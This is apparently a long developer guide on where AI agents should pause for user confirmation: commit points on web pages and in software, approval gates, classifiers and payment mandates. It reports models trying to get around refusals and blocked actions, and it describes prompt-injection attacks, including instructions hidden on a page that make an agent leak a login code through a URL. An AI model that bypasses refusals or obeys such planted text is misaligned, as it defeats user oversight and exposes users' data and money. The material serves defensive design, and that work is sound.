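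The Lisbon traveller's instruction falls between the two, since it doesn't specify the hotel or the cancellation terms. A reasonable test is whether two quite different actions would fit the wording and the user would care which one the agent took. By that test, her pre-approval covers her contact details but not the payment.

OpenAI would have the agent ask before paying, even if the user has already told it to book "this room for up to €180". That is sensible for a hotel, because the agent could choose the wrong month and still stay within the spending limit. For a €3 parking ticket, the interruption may well be worse for the user than the mistake would be.

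Payment companies are working on permissions that a computer can check. Under the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), a technical standard for purchases by agents, a user who is present approves the exact checkout. If she won't be present, she approves a set of limits in advance, and the agent may buy only what fits them. Eco's *AP2 Agent Payments Protocol Explained*, a summary from a payments company, lists limits on the merchant, items, budget, payee, dates and repeat purchases. The permission should also expire once the agent has had time to finish the task.

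A limit on the amount isn't enough without the other limits. An agent allowed to spend up to €180 can lose the user €1,800 if it may do so ten times. The payments company Stripe has so far kept agents' permissions fairly narrow. Its *Enable agents to spend* explains that an agent using Stripe's Link wallet asks to spend a specific amount at a specific seller and, after the user approves, gets card details that work only once. Stripe's *Giving agents the ability to pay* says that the user has to review each request for now, but that the company plans to add spending limits. Link's *Give your agent a wallet you control* already advertises the option of approving a budget and letting the agent handle the rest.

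A standing permission lasts beyond a single task. In Anthropic's browser agent, the user can choose "Always allow actions on this site", but the agent will still ask before it downloads a file, enters sensitive information or grants an authorisation. The user can withdraw the permission later, as she can with Google's permission to sign in to a site using a saved password. Permission for a whole site can be too broad because it covers very different actions, and someone who trusts an agent to read her webmail has not necessarily agreed to let it reply.

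### When nobody is there to answer

Many agents now run on a schedule, often while the user is asleep. According to OpenAI's *Scheduled tasks in ChatGPT*, a task may need approval to send a message or change outside data, and it then pauses until the user reviews the action. Pausing is the safest default, but an unanswered prompt can also hold up later work. OpenAI suggests checking for a pending approval when a task that reacts to incoming messages stops responding.

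Glean allows only a small set of writes in the background and runs them without a prompt, so the safety of this approach depends on which writes are in the set. For agents that use its inbox feature, Glean can notify the user when a run is waiting for approval. Google's *Use Gemini Agent for multi-step tasks in Gemini Apps* is more cautious and advises against scheduling important or sensitive tasks, because a user who is offline may not be able to stop the agent.

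The agent should wait for confirmation when a delay does little harm, as with most email. Waiting doesn't work for concert tickets that go on sale at three in the morning, so the user needs to give a narrow permission before she goes to bed, such as two seats, at most €80 each, from this seller, tonight only. If nothing fits, the agent should buy nothing and tell her in the morning. If she approves a request hours after the agent sent it, the agent has to check that the price and other details haven't changed before it acts.

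### When undo is better than asking

If the user can easily undo an action, the agent may not need to ask about it. In the hotel example, using the invented figures from earlier, reading the summary page saves the traveller about €13 on average at the €240 rate. At the €280 rate, she could notice the same mistakes in the booking email and cancel for free. If there is a one-in-five chance that she doesn't read the email before 12 May, the prompt saves her about €3 on average. That may still be worth half a minute of her time, but the case for interrupting her is much weaker.

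Cloudscape recommends telling the user beforehand whether a change is permanent, and putting a "Revert changes" option next to the completed action where possible. Developers can also make an action easier to take back:

- With a draft, nothing goes out until the user sends it, and she can read it whenever she likes. For email this is usually better than a prompt. It is less private in a shared document, where colleagues may read the draft first.
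- A recoverable bin lets the user restore a deleted file until someone empties the bin or the system clears it.
- A delay before sending gives her time to cancel a message. Ten seconds is enough for a person who has just pressed the button and regrets it, but not for someone whose agent is working in another window. She would need a notification and perhaps an hour.

These methods stop working once the user can no longer control the effect. Deleting a message from a shared channel doesn't help if a colleague has already read it. A refund depends on the seller or the bank, and cancelling an order won't recover money that a fraudster has already withdrawn. The agent should ask for confirmation before taking such actions.

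An action also becomes harder to undo when later steps depend on it. Glean's agents can create a record and use its ID in the next step. Deleting that record an hour later may break anything that refers to it.

Agents are also unreliable at undoing their own changes. OpenAI tested whether its models could reverse their changes after long tasks while leaving the user's work alone. GPT-5.4 scored 0.18 out of 1 for reversing its changes perfectly and 0.53 for preserving the user's work. The best earlier model in the comparison scored 0.09 and 0.18. Newer models may do better, but restoring a copy saved before the task is still safer than relying on the agent to undo its changes.

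### Sorting two tasks

We can consider the Lisbon booking at the non-refundable rate alongside a second task. A user tells an agent to free up 20 gigabytes on his laptop by clearing out his Downloads folder, which holds old installers, duplicate photos and a scanned contract.

| Action | What matters most | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Type the traveller's name and email address | She named both details and their purpose | Go ahead |
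| Subscribe her to the hotel's newsletter | She didn't request it | Leave the box empty |
| Accept the booking terms | They bind her only if she books | Include them in the payment prompt |
| Pay €240 | She can't get the money back | Ask |
| Move installers and duplicates to the bin | He can restore them | Go ahead |
| Delete the contract | The agent finds no other copy | Leave it and tell him |
| Empty the bin | He can't easily restore the files | Ask, with a list |

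Some developers would disagree with some of the rows. Google's Chrome agent would hand over to the traveller for both the terms and the payment, and Anthropic's would leave the payment to her. On the laptop, OpenAI's rules are ambiguous about the first clean-up step, putting files in the bin. Moving files needs only pre-approval, while deleting them always needs confirmation, and this step could count as either. It is closer to moving them because he can restore the files.

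Files in the bin usually still take up disk space, so the agent can free the 20 gigabytes only by permanently deleting them. It still needs to ask before doing that. It should sort the folder without interrupting him, then show him what it wants to erase and how much space that would free. The bin may also contain files he put there himself earlier. His instruction covered only the Downloads folder, so the agent should permanently delete only the files it moved.

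## Finding the commit point in web and software workflows

After a developer decides which actions need confirmation, the agent still has to recognise them when they come up. In an earlier version of its developer guide, OpenAI told developers to have the agent "pause exactly when the next action would create external risk". That is hard to do without knowing which click creates the risk. Websites and software offer several clues, but none is reliable by itself.

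### Signals on a web page

The wording on a button is the most obvious clue to the commit point. "Pay €94.90" and "Delete account" are clear, but many labels are ambiguous. "Continue" may open the next page of a form or submit the whole form. "Confirm" may refer to an address or to an order. On most sites, "Checkout" only opens the page where shoppers enter their details, though it sounds like the end of a purchase. *WebGuard* (Zheng, Liao and colleagues, 2025) found that language models tended to label a "Checkout" button as high-risk, even though clicking it doesn't necessarily submit an order.

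A review page, like the summary page in the hotel example, usually comes just before the commit point, but some shops skip it. Others show an almost identical summary after the order has gone through, so an agent that waits for a summary may ask permission for something it has already done. An airline may put its summary before several pages that sell seats and baggage, where the total can still change.

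Submitting a form, which sends its contents to the website, is a more technical sign that something is about to happen. But a search box is also a form, and a long application may submit one at the end of every page just to save the user's progress. In Zheng and colleagues' example of a US passport application, only the final "Submit" files the application, but models often labelled the steps before it as high-risk too.

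The browser's requests give another clue. Browsers and websites exchange data through HTTP, and every HTTP request has a method. The current standard, RFC 9110, defines two properties of methods that are easy to confuse:

- A method is safe if the request only asks to read something. GET, which the browser uses to open a page, is safe.
- A method is idempotent if sending the same request twice should have the same effect as sending it once. DELETE is idempotent but not safe. POST, which most order forms use, is neither.

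A harness with access to the agent's HTTP requests could let GET requests through and check the others more carefully. This would catch most purchases, but it relies on the site's developer choosing a method that matches what the request does. Some sites cancel a subscription when someone opens a link, which sends only a GET request. Others use POST for ordinary searches, so the harness would ask for unnecessary confirmation (over-asking).

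An idempotent action can still be irreversible. Deleting a file is idempotent because doing it twice has the same effect as doing it once, but the file is still gone. Idempotence matters when an action fails halfway. If the connection drops just after the agent clicks "Pay", a second POST request may create a second order, so the agent should check the order history before trying again.

European Union law makes one of these signals, the button label, more dependable. Under Article 8 of the Consumer Rights Directive, a button that places a paid order must be labelled "order with obligation to pay" or an equally clear phrase. Otherwise, the order doesn't bind the consumer. An agent can therefore find the commit point in a compliant shop by reading the button. But the rule doesn't cover business purchases, messages or deletions, and an agent can't assume that every shop complies. If a shop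 doesn't, the consumer may still have to pursue it for a refund, even though the order wasn't binding.

### Commit points without a final button

Some actions take effect without anything that looks like a last step:

- A one-click purchase charges a saved card straight from the product page. The "Buy now" button often sits right next to "Add to cart", which commits the user to nothing. The agent should take the cart route, because that normally leads to a page with the full price.
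- A shared document with autosave has no "Save" button, and colleagues can see each change as the agent types it. The commit point is the first keystroke. The agent can avoid the problem by working in a private copy and asking before it replaces the original text.
- A sharing setting may change from "Only me" to "Anyone with the link" as soon as someone clicks it. The agent has to ask before that click. Switching the setting back stops new visitors, but it doesn't retrieve copies that people have already made.
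- A free trial costs nothing on the day, and the charge comes a month later without another click. The user commits herself when she starts the trial. The confirmation prompt should therefore give the later price and the last day to cancel, since the agent may not be running when the charge arrives.

Of these, the free trial is probably the easiest for an agent to get wrong, because the page truthfully shows a total of €0.

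### When typing counts as sending

OpenAI makes one exception to its advice against asking early. If the agent is about to type sensitive data into a form, it should ask before typing, not before submitting. This is probably because a web page can read a field after every key press. Address fields do this to suggest completions, and some shops save an email address as soon as it is typed so they can send a reminder if the customer leaves without buying. By the time the agent reaches "Submit", the site may already have the data, and clearing the field won't get it back. A screenshot doesn't show whether a page works this way, so the agent has to assume that it might.

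The same rule applies to opening a URL that contains sensitive data, even though opening a link looks like reading and HTTP treats it as safe. The browser has to send the address to the site to open the page, so if the address ends with a patient's name and diagnosis, the site receives both. Its server will often log them, and scripts from advertising or analytics companies on the page may be able to read them as well.

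Opening a link can send data, and attackers can use this. An attacker might hide instructions on a page for the agent to open a link with the user's one-time login code added to the end. The attacker would get the code even though the agent never filled in a form or pressed a "Send" button.

If the agent followed the rule without exceptions, it would stop at almost every form. Pre-approval prevents most of these stops, but search boxes are harder to judge. Someone who asks an agent to look up a symptom probably expects it to type the symptom into a search engine, but might not want it to add her name and date of birth.

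### A site's own "are you sure?" dialog

Many sites show a confirmation dialog after a click on "Delete". This is about as clear a sign of a commit point as a website gives. The dialog often contains facts the agent didn't already have, such as how many files will be deleted or who will lose access, and the agent should include these in its own confirmation prompt.

The dialog's designers assumed that a person was at the mouse and might have clicked by accident, so it doesn't protect the user from the agent. An agent trying to finish the task may click through it, and the site usually can't tell who clicked. OpenAI lets an agent accept these warnings if the user allowed it in the instruction. But OpenAI also wants confirmation for every deletion, so an agent with that permission still has to ask before it deletes anything.

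The agent should ask the user before clicking "Delete", unless the developer knows that the site always shows a confirmation dialog. If it does, the agent can click first and pause when the dialog opens, because it will then have more to show the user. Otherwise, the first click may delete the item immediately. The user may have ticked "Don't ask again", or the site may ask about folders but not about single files.

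Extra dialogs also slow agents down. Gao (2026), in *A Design System for Agent-Friendly Interfaces*, describes Affora, a set of rules and components for interfaces that people and agents share. In one experiment with three models, Gao tested seven principles of interface design and found that adding confirmation increased interaction cost. Gao notes that the experiment didn't measure the safety value of confirmation, so the result isn't an argument against it.

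Another of Gao's experiments compared nine ways of building the same interface components: plain HTML and eight popular libraries. Agents succeeded in only 10 of 27 attempts on tasks with a toast, a short message that pops up and disappears, compared with 19 of 27 on tasks with a dialog box. There were only three attempts per version, so the numbers are rough. Still, an agent that misses a brief "Order placed" message may well place the order again. Gao recommends keeping the outcome of an action visible on the page.

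### Commit points in software

Software developers have long had ways to separate preparing a change from making it, so commit points are often clearer in their tools than on a shopping site. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), an interview and survey study of software practitioners, found that they care whether an agent's action matches what they wanted, whether they can undo it, and whether they can work out afterwards what happened.

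| Task | What the agent can do first | Commit point | How to go back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change cloud servers | Run a dry run, which lists the changes without making them | Apply the changes | Depends on the change; a deleted disk may be gone |
| Change a database | Make the changes in a transaction and inspect them | Commit the transaction | Restore a backup or write the reverse change |
| Overwrite a shared code branch | Edit and save versions on its own machine | Force-push | Find someone who still has the old version |
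| Release a new version of an app | Build and test it | Send users to the new version | Release the old version again |
| Delete files | List them and look for a backup | Delete them permanently | Restore the backup |

A dry run goes out of date if a colleague changes the servers before the user approves it, and the tool may then make changes the user never saw. Some tools can save the list of changes and then apply exactly that list, or refuse if the servers have changed since. The agent should use this option where it exists.

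A database transaction groups several changes so that the database makes them permanent together or not at all. Until the agent sends COMMIT, it can send ROLLBACK to discard the changes. However, many database programs commit each change immediately unless someone has explicitly started a transaction. Some also commit automatically when a command changes the structure of a table. A rollback affects only the database, so it can't recall an email that another program has already sent to a customer because of the change.

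In Git, the program most developers use to track versions of their code, a commit saves a version on the developer's own machine, so it isn't a commit point in the sense used here. An ordinary push adds that version to the team's shared copy. A force-push replaces what was there, possibly including a colleague's work, though Git has a safer form that fails if the shared copy has changed unexpectedly. An ordinary push can also do lasting harm, for instance by publishing a password in a public project.

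Many teams release new code automatically once someone merges it into the main branch. The merge is then the commit point because it is the last human decision, and an agent that waits for a "Deploy" button before asking for confirmation will ask too late. Restoring the old version doesn't undo what the new one has done to the data.

An agent checking for a backup before deleting a file shouldn't count a second server that copies every change from the first, because that server will copy the deletion too. The only convincing test of a backup is to restore the file from it to another location before deleting the original.

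### Labels on tools

Many agents act by calling tools instead of working through a screen. Tools are functions, such as "send email" or "delete file", that a program makes available to the model. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), a widely used open standard for connecting models to tools, lets developers attach separate hints that a tool is read-only, possibly destructive, or idempotent (repeating the same call has no further effect). If a developer leaves the hints out, the standard sensibly treats the tool as possibly destructive by default.

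A hint is only a claim by whoever wrote the tool. The protocol doesn't prevent a tool marked "read-only" from deleting files. The developer may be malicious, or may have added a feature and forgotten to update the hint. According to the standard, applications should not base decisions on hints from sources they don't trust.

Even an accurate hint can mislead. In MCP, a tool is destructive if it may change or remove something that already exists, rather than only add something new. Sending an email only adds something, so a developer can correctly mark an email tool as non-destructive, even though nobody can unsend the email. A hint also applies to the whole tool, so a tool that can run any database command has the same label whether the agent uses it to count customer records or delete them.

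The agent's developer can avoid much of this by splitting such a tool into a reading tool and a writing tool, and giving the reading tool a database account without permission to change data. The "read-only" label is then true whatever the tool's code does, because the database will reject any change.

### Detecting commit points automatically

Nobody can list every button on the web in advance, so several research groups have tried to detect risky actions automatically. Magentic-UI, Microsoft's research prototype, uses an action guard that combines a fixed list with a language model. Mozannar and colleagues describe these steps:

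1. Before the agent acts, the guard looks up the type of action. The developer has marked each type as always, maybe or never irreversible.
2. If the type is always irreversible, such as uploading a file, the guard asks the user.
3. If it is never irreversible, such as scrolling, the action goes ahead.
4. If it is maybe irreversible, such as clicking a button, a language model reads the proposed action and the history, and decides whether the user has to approve it.

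The model in step 4 has to assess whether the action could affect the user's safety or security, would be hard to undo, affects data, privacy or the system in an important way, or affects other people. It should require approval if any answer is yes or uncertain.

The fixed list handles the easy cases predictably and with little computation. But most commit points on the web are clicks, so the hard cases all go to the model. If a developer wrongly marks a type of action as never irreversible, the model never checks it. The model's instructions are also a bit inconsistent. They require approval for code that creates files the user hasn't approved, but they also list creating files as needing no approval.

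Mozannar and colleagues tested Magentic-UI in 24 adversarial scenarios, including fake browser updates and web pages with malicious instructions, and none of the attacks worked. But the system also ran in isolated containers and asked the user to approve new plans, so the result doesn't measure how often the guard itself is right.

#### What makes an action hard to undo

The instructions for Magentic-UI's guard drew on a study of phone apps by Zhang, Schoop and colleagues (2024), *From Interaction to Impact*. They held workshops with 12 experts to work out which actions in an app have serious consequences. They had begun with three levels of reversibility, from instantly reversible to irreversible without outside help, but the experts thought this was too simple. Zhang and colleagues added three considerations:

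- Time can run out. Some messaging apps let the sender take back a message for only a couple of minutes.
- The stage of the process matters. It is easier to cancel an order just after placing it than after the shop has shipped it.
- Undoing an action can leave traces, such as notifications or confirmation emails.

Because of the first two, no label on a button can be permanently right. For example, "Cancel order" can safely undo an order on Monday but may do nothing by Wednesday.

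Zhang and colleagues found that existing datasets contained mostly harmless browsing and searching, so they collected 250 recordings of tasks with real consequences and added 1,319 examples from two older datasets. They compared language models' judgments with those of people, who rated how much control a user would need over each action. Giving the models the list of categories improved their predictions, but they still overestimated the impact of actions and did poorly on the subtler categories. The study also doesn't show whether a model would find the exact commit point, because it treats a whole sequence of taps, including the final one, as a single action.

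#### How accurate the classifiers are

Zheng and colleagues labelled individual actions instead. Trained annotators spent up to an hour on each of 193 websites, looking for anything that would change something, and collected 4,939 actions in total. They used three labels:

- SAFE actions have only trivial effects, such as typing a review without posting it.
- LOW actions have minor, reversible effects on the user alone, such as adding an item to a cart.
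- HIGH actions have significant or irreversible effects, or may affect others or involve legal, financial or ethical risks. Sending an email and scheduling a test drive are both HIGH.

The annotators carried out an action only if they couldn't otherwise tell how risky it was, and they could change its label after seeing what it did. So even trained people sometimes had to take an action to learn how risky it was, which an agent must not do.

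The most important measure is recall, the share of HIGH actions that a model labelled HIGH. The table shows it as a percentage for four sets of test websites. Zheng and colleagues tested most of the models on screenshots and, separately, on text versions of the pages, and the table shows the better score. The two rows for Qwen, a small open model, use screenshots only.

| Model | Rarely visited sites | New kinds of site | New sites of a familiar kind | Familiar sites |
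|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 31 | 39 | 51 | 43 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 48 | 41 | 59 | 47 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 64 | 66 | 80 | 78 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 14 | 22 | 21 | 20 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B, trained on WebGuard | 86 | 67 | 90 | 83 |

GPT-4o-mini's scores are surprisingly good for a small model, but it got them by labelling far too many actions as HIGH. In the same format, it recognised only between 7% and 22% of the LOW actions. A guard based on it would constantly interrupt the user for things like adding items to a cart. The reasoning models, o3 and a version of Claude 3.7 Sonnet that thinks for longer, were more accurate overall but tended to underestimate HIGH actions. Zhang and colleagues had found that models overestimate impact, so the direction of the error seems to depend on the model and on how researchers define the labels.

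Training raised the small Qwen model's recall on HIGH actions from 20% to 76% across all the test sites, and its accuracy over the three labels from 37% to 80%. But it did worst on kinds of site it hadn't seen in training. At 76% recall, a user whose agent takes 20 HIGH actions a month would get no HIGH warning for about five of them. She could have the agent pause for LOW actions too, which would catch the HIGH actions the model had mistaken for LOW, but she would then have to approve a lot of trivial steps.

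These models all date from 2025 or earlier, and current ones may do much better, but the errors with "Checkout" and the passport application are still worth testing for. In both, the model identified the task as serious but failed to identify which step made it take effect. This is a bad error for point-of-risk confirmation because the agent asks too early, when the user has less to check.

#### Training the agent to stop

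Microsoft also tried building the pause into the agent itself. *Fara-7B* (Awadallah, Lara and colleagues, 2025) describes a small browser agent that learned to stop at "critical points". These are binding transactions or agreements that need the user's permission to use personal information, to communicate as a person would, or to do something hard to reverse. In a flight booking, for example, the critical point comes after the agent has found the flight but before it buys anything.

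To produce the training examples, one model directed another that operated the browser. After each action, the directing model looked at the history and the last two screenshots and recorded whether the agent was about to reveal personal information or do something irreversible. If so, the system disabled every action except stopping. Leaving that action available, rather than ending the run automatically, made the browsing model reason about why it was stopping, and Fara-7B could learn from that reasoning. Awadallah and colleagues ensured that none of the 145,000 training examples went past a critical point. They acknowledge that, as a result, the agent may not behave as expected once it is past one.

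In *Fara-1.5*, Awadallah, Gupta and colleagues (2026) present a successor that asks for approval and then continues. They built six imitation websites, including an email service and a marketplace, where the agent could practise irreversible actions safely. After a task meant to change something, they compared the site's database with a copy from before the run to see what the agent had done. Developers can't normally make this comparison on someone else's website.

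For each task, a language model judged whether the user had permitted the irreversible action, given all the task details, and supplied the necessary personal information. The researchers then rejected any training run in which the agent crossed a critical point without approval. Their standard for approval is looser than OpenAI's. If a user writes "book me a flight" and adds that the agent may submit the purchase, Fara-1.5 should ask for the missing details and then pay without asking again.

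The largest Fara-1.5 model completed 72.3% of the tasks on Online-Mind2Web, a set of 300 tasks on popular websites. This score is weak evidence of whether the model asks at the right moment, because no user was present during the test. Whenever the agent asked a question, it received an automated instruction to continue without crossing a critical point.

Benchmarks can reward the wrong behaviour. The first version of WebTailBench, Microsoft's set of web tasks, penalised agents for stopping at a page that required customer details, even when they would have had to invent those details to continue. Awadallah and colleagues have since changed the scoring so that stopping there counts as success.

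On this evidence, a developer shouldn't rely on a classifier alone for payments, deletions or messages. If the agent regularly uses the same few sites or tools, the developer can find their commit points by hand and put them on a fixed list. The classifier can then cover the rest, where a mistake is more likely but usually does less harm.

### Where to pause in a checkout

Suppose a user tells an agent to buy a particular pair of running shoes in size 42 from a shop he names, for no more than €110. His card is saved in his account there, but he has moved, so he gives the agent his new address.

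| Step | What the agent does | What happens | Pause first? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Clicks "Add to cart", not "Buy now" | The cart changes; "Buy now" would have charged his card | No |
| 2 | Clicks "Checkout" | The order form opens | No |
| 3 | Types the new address | The shop may receive it at once | No, he approved this use |
| 4 | Clicks "Continue" | The shop saves the address | No |
| 5 | Unticks a free trial of faster delivery | He avoids a monthly fee that would start in 30 days | No |
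| 6 | Reads the review page | Nothing | No |
| 7 | Clicks "Order with obligation to pay" | The shop takes the order and charges his card | Yes |

The agent should pause between steps 6 and 7. The buttons at steps 2 and 4 don't complete the purchase, though their labels suggest they might. The dangerous controls are "Buy now" at step 1, which skips the review page, and the ticked box at step 5, which would have become part of the order at step 7 without changing the total.

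If the user had asked for the shoes without naming a shop, the agent would also have to pause before step 3, because he would have agreed to have his address used for a delivery but not to have it shared with a company he had never heard of.

After step 7, his bank may ask him to approve the payment in its app. This is a useful second check, but the bank typically shows only the shop and the amount, so he won't see there that the agent has ordered size 43.

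### Where to pause in a database change

In the second task, an engineer asks an agent to delete all customer accounts unused for five years. The commit point is easy to find because the database has a commit command, but it isn't the best place to wait for a person to confirm.

1. The agent counts the matching accounts with a database login that can only read. There are 1,204.
2. It restores last night's backup to a separate test database. This shows that the backup works.
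3. It runs the deletion on the test copy and compares the tables before and after. The deletion has also removed 8,310 old orders, because the database deletes a customer's orders along with the account.
4. It asks the engineer for approval. The prompt gives both numbers and the time of the backup, and includes the list of accounts.
5. After he approves, it starts a transaction on the live database and deletes only the accounts on that list, leaving out any that someone has used in the meantime.
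6. It checks that the numbers of deleted accounts and orders are no higher than those he approved. If they are, it sends ROLLBACK and goes back to step 4.
7. It sends COMMIT.

The commit point is step 7, but the agent pauses at step 4. If it ran the deletion on the live database and asked the engineer just before COMMIT, the open transaction could block other programs that need the same records. If he is at lunch when the prompt arrives, the shop's customers may be unable to change their orders until he comes back. Asking at step 4 avoids this, and the check at step 6 ensures that the agent doesn't delete more than he approved.

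The trial run at step 3 makes the prompt worth reading. The engineer asked about accounts and may not have thought about orders, some of which the company may have to keep for its tax records. He can decline at that point without having lost anything. The agent also has to make sure the test database isn't connected to the company's email system, or the trial run could email 1,204 people to say that their accounts are closed.

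## Making the agent stop and wait

Developers can train or instruct the model to stop at the commit point and ask the user for confirmation. They can also build an approval gate, code outside the model that blocks an action until it has a record of the user's approval. Many products need both, but most published results measure only how well the model asks.

### Why the model's own question isn't enough

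When confirmation is left to the model, it takes place entirely in the conversation. The agent writes "Shall I book this room for €240?", the traveller answers "yes", and the model requests a click. Nothing outside the model connects that click to her answer. The harness would also have run a click requested without asking her, or a click on a different button.

Relying on the model has the advantage of flexibility. A model can read a page that no developer has looked at and recognise that a ticked box will start a subscription. It usually does this, but not always, and text on a page can mislead it. Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems against attacks, tried 1,810 attacks that hide instructions in material the agent reads. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), an attacker with 15 attempts per scenario succeeded an estimated 8.5% of the time against GPT-6 Astra with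 its safeguards on, and 27.0% against the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. The attacks aimed at outcomes that a confirmation should prevent, such as data theft and unauthorised payments.

A gate keeps working when the model forgets its instructions or follows someone else's. However, it can block only the actions that pass through it. If the agent can also pay by typing a command the developer overlooked, a gate on the browser won't stop the payment. The gate also has to recognise the commit point, which is difficult.

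So it makes sense to let the model add pauses but never remove them. The gate stops the agent before it uses any button or tool on the developer's list, even if the model rates the action as safe. The model can trigger a confirmation request for any other action it rates as risky.

Operator's watch mode was an early case of enforcement outside the model. OpenAI's software paused the agent on email sites and a few others whenever the user became inactive or left the page. This ensured that someone was at the computer, but not that they were reading.

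### How an approval gate works

Suppose the Lisbon traveller has chosen the non-refundable room, and the agent has reached the summary page.

1. **Intercept.** The model requests a left click at certain coordinates. The harness holds the request.
2. **Classify.** The gate looks up what is at those coordinates, finds "Book and pay", and applies the rule that payments need approval.
3. **Pause.** The harness runs nothing else in that browser and shows the traveller the hotel, the dates, the price and the terms.
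4. **Record the answer.** The gate stores her answer with the details she saw, the time, and a number that identifies this one booking.
5. **Check that nothing has changed.** The harness reads the page again and compares it with the stored details.
6. **Execute only what she approved.** It clicks the button once.
7. **Verify the outcome.** It opens her list of bookings and checks that there is exactly one, for the right nights.

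In step 3, the harness should take the details from the page, not from the model's description. If the model has selected the wrong date, its description may well give the intended date instead, and the traveller then approves something that isn't on the screen.

Step 5 is easy to leave out because pages rarely change during a developer's own tests. On a real site, a banner can load late and push everything down, so the approved coordinates point at another button. OpenAI's guide to computer use includes a small code sample that handles this, in which the agent has to open the pickup details on a fictional parcel page. The harness permits only screenshots and a plain left click within the borders of one control. It applies this rule when the model requests the click and again in the function that performs it, because, according to a code comment, the page "may have changed after approval".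 If the control has moved away from the click, the program stops with an error.

In this sample, a rule in the code gives approval instead of a person, so the page has hardly any time to change. A traveller might take ten minutes to answer, and the page could change in that time. The sample also checks only the position of the click. On a payment page, the same check would accept a button in the right place even if the price had gone up. Another of OpenAI's samples, a form for visitor badges, comes closer to checking content. It lets the agent type into the name field only if the text is exactly "Mira", and at the end it compares the message on the page with "Badge ready: Mira".

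The price can still change in the short time between the second check and the click. Programmers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use problem. The only complete solution is for the seller's computer to compare the prices, for example by receiving the approved price with the order and refusing the order if the price has changed. Some tools work this way, but most shopping pages don't let an agent request this check.

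#### Who carries out the action

Amazon Bedrock, a cloud service for building AI applications, lets developers pause the agent in two places. With *user confirmation*, the developer marks an action as needing approval. When the model tries to use it, Bedrock sends the application the action's name and the values the model chose, such as a hotel and two dates. The application shows them to the user and returns the user's answer. If the user approves, Bedrock runs the action.

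With *return of control*, Bedrock sends the same information but doesn't run anything. The application carries out the action itself and reports the result to the model. It can therefore fetch the price again, pass a large order to the traveller's manager, or let the traveller correct a date.

User confirmation takes less work and is fine when the answer is a simple yes or no. For payments, return of control is probably the better choice, because the developer's own code can then do steps 5 to 7. With either option, the developer has to make sure a person answers, because an application could return "yes" to every request without showing it to anyone.

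### Tying approval to exact details

The traveller approved one particular booking, so the gate needs to store more than "approved". The harness can put the booking details in a fixed order and compute a hash from them, a short string that changes if any detail changes. Just before the click, it computes the hash again from the current page. If the two hashes don't match, her approval doesn't apply and the agent has to ask again.

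The developer has to choose which details the approval covers. For the hotel, these are the site, the property, the room, the nights, the number of guests, the total, the cancellation terms and the card. The approval shouldn't cover the whole page, because a changed advertisement or an updated count of people viewing the hotel would then cancel it. The total might not need to match exactly. Few people would want another prompt if it dropped from €240 to €235, so the gate can check the total against a maximum and require an exact match for the other details.

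The EU's second Payment Services Directive already requires banks to do something similar. When a customer authenticates an online payment, the bank must show them the amount and the payee, and tie the authentication code to both. If either changes, the code stops being valid. Some payments are exempt, including some small ones. Where the rule applies, an agent that obtains a code to pay one hotel €240 can't use it to pay €280 or to pay someone else. But the code doesn't cover other details of a purchase, such as the dates of a hotel stay or the size of running shoes.

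Signed purchase mandates can also cover those other details. In AP2, the agent payment standard described earlier, a mandate is a digitally signed record of what the user has allowed. Only the holder of a secret key can produce the signature, anyone can check it, and the check fails if someone alters the record. For a purchase with the user present, the seller signs the contents of the cart, and the user approves them with a key on her own device. The seller and the payment company can then compare the order with the mandate without trusting the agent. This works only with sellers that support the standard, and a valid signature doesn't show that the user read the cart before signing.

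### Batches and scripts

Suppose the model returns three actions in one turn: type an arrival time, click "Book and pay", then click "Add airport transfer". The harness runs the first and stops before the second. If the traveller approves, it is safer to perform the approved click, discard the third action and send the model a new screenshot, because the model chose the position of the third click before the booking changed the page. The harness also mustn't treat a batch labelled "completed" as already run. OpenAI explains that the label means only that the model has finished writing the batch.

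Scripts are harder to deal with. A script can open five tabs in a loop and press the first button on each, and the buttons may not be determined until it runs. So even a programmer who reads every line can't always tell what she is approving. OpenAI leaves the problem to the developer, whose code for running scripts must "apply your permission rules".

The gate has to sit below the script, at a point every action passes through. One option is to give the script only a few commands. It can read the page and fill in fields freely, but its only command for submitting a form calls the gate. Another option is to hold the browser's outgoing requests. OpenAI's parcel sample blocks every request the page makes, and a developer could use the same mechanism to hold only the request that places an order. This works no matter which button the script clicks, but the developer has to know how to identify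 that request, and the page may time out if the user is slow to respond.

The simplest protection is to keep saved cards out of the browser profile, so that no script can charge one. The harness can supply the card after the traveller approves.

### Refusals, silence and repeated orders

If the traveller says no, the harness has to make sure the agent doesn't find another way to do the same thing. OpenAI tested whether models try to get around a refusal using Auto-review, a feature of its coding agent Codex in which a second model blocks commands it judges unsafe. The message to the agent explains the decision and tells it not to try anything substantively similar. Each test began just after a refusal. At its highest reasoning setting, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get around the refusal in 5% of runs, nearly always by submitting much the same command again. In 0.3% of cases, it exploited a gap in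 a badly configured reviewer. GPT-6 Astra never tried to get around the refusal.

The models did worse when the obstacle was a warning in the environment, such as an "access denied" error. GPT-5.6 Sol looked for another way to finish the task in 64% of runs and GPT-6 Astra in 19%. OpenAI notes that the stakes were mostly low and that it had switched off the surrounding safeguards. The refusals also didn't come from a person in either test. Even with these caveats, 19% is a high rate of trying to get around a barrier.

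A gate should therefore record a refusal by the effect of the action rather than the exact click. If the traveller declines this hotel for these nights, the agent shouldn't be able to book it through another site five minutes later. To prevent that, the gate has to compare the property and dates of any new booking with those it has already stored.

If the person doesn't answer, the agent should treat that as a no. An approval should also expire, for the same reasons that apply to agents running overnight. A late answer is harder to act on because the model's conversation and the browser are separate. OpenAI warns that continuing the conversation doesn't restore a browser session or a login, so the harness may have to sign in again and rebuild the summary page. It should then treat the page as new and compare everything on it with what the person approved.

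Preventing duplicate orders is mostly a matter of when the gate marks an approval as used. Suppose the harness clicks "Book and pay" and the connection drops. If the gate marks the approval as used only after the site confirms the booking, a restarted program will find an unused approval and book a second room. So the gate should mark it as used immediately before the click. If the program then crashes, the approval is marked as used but the outcome is unknown, so the harness has to check for the booking before doing anything else.

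Many payment services also protect against duplicate charges when software contacts them directly. The software sends a unique number, called an idempotency key, with each payment. If the same key arrives twice, the service returns the first result and doesn't charge again. An agent that clicks through a web page usually can't add one.

### How often models ask

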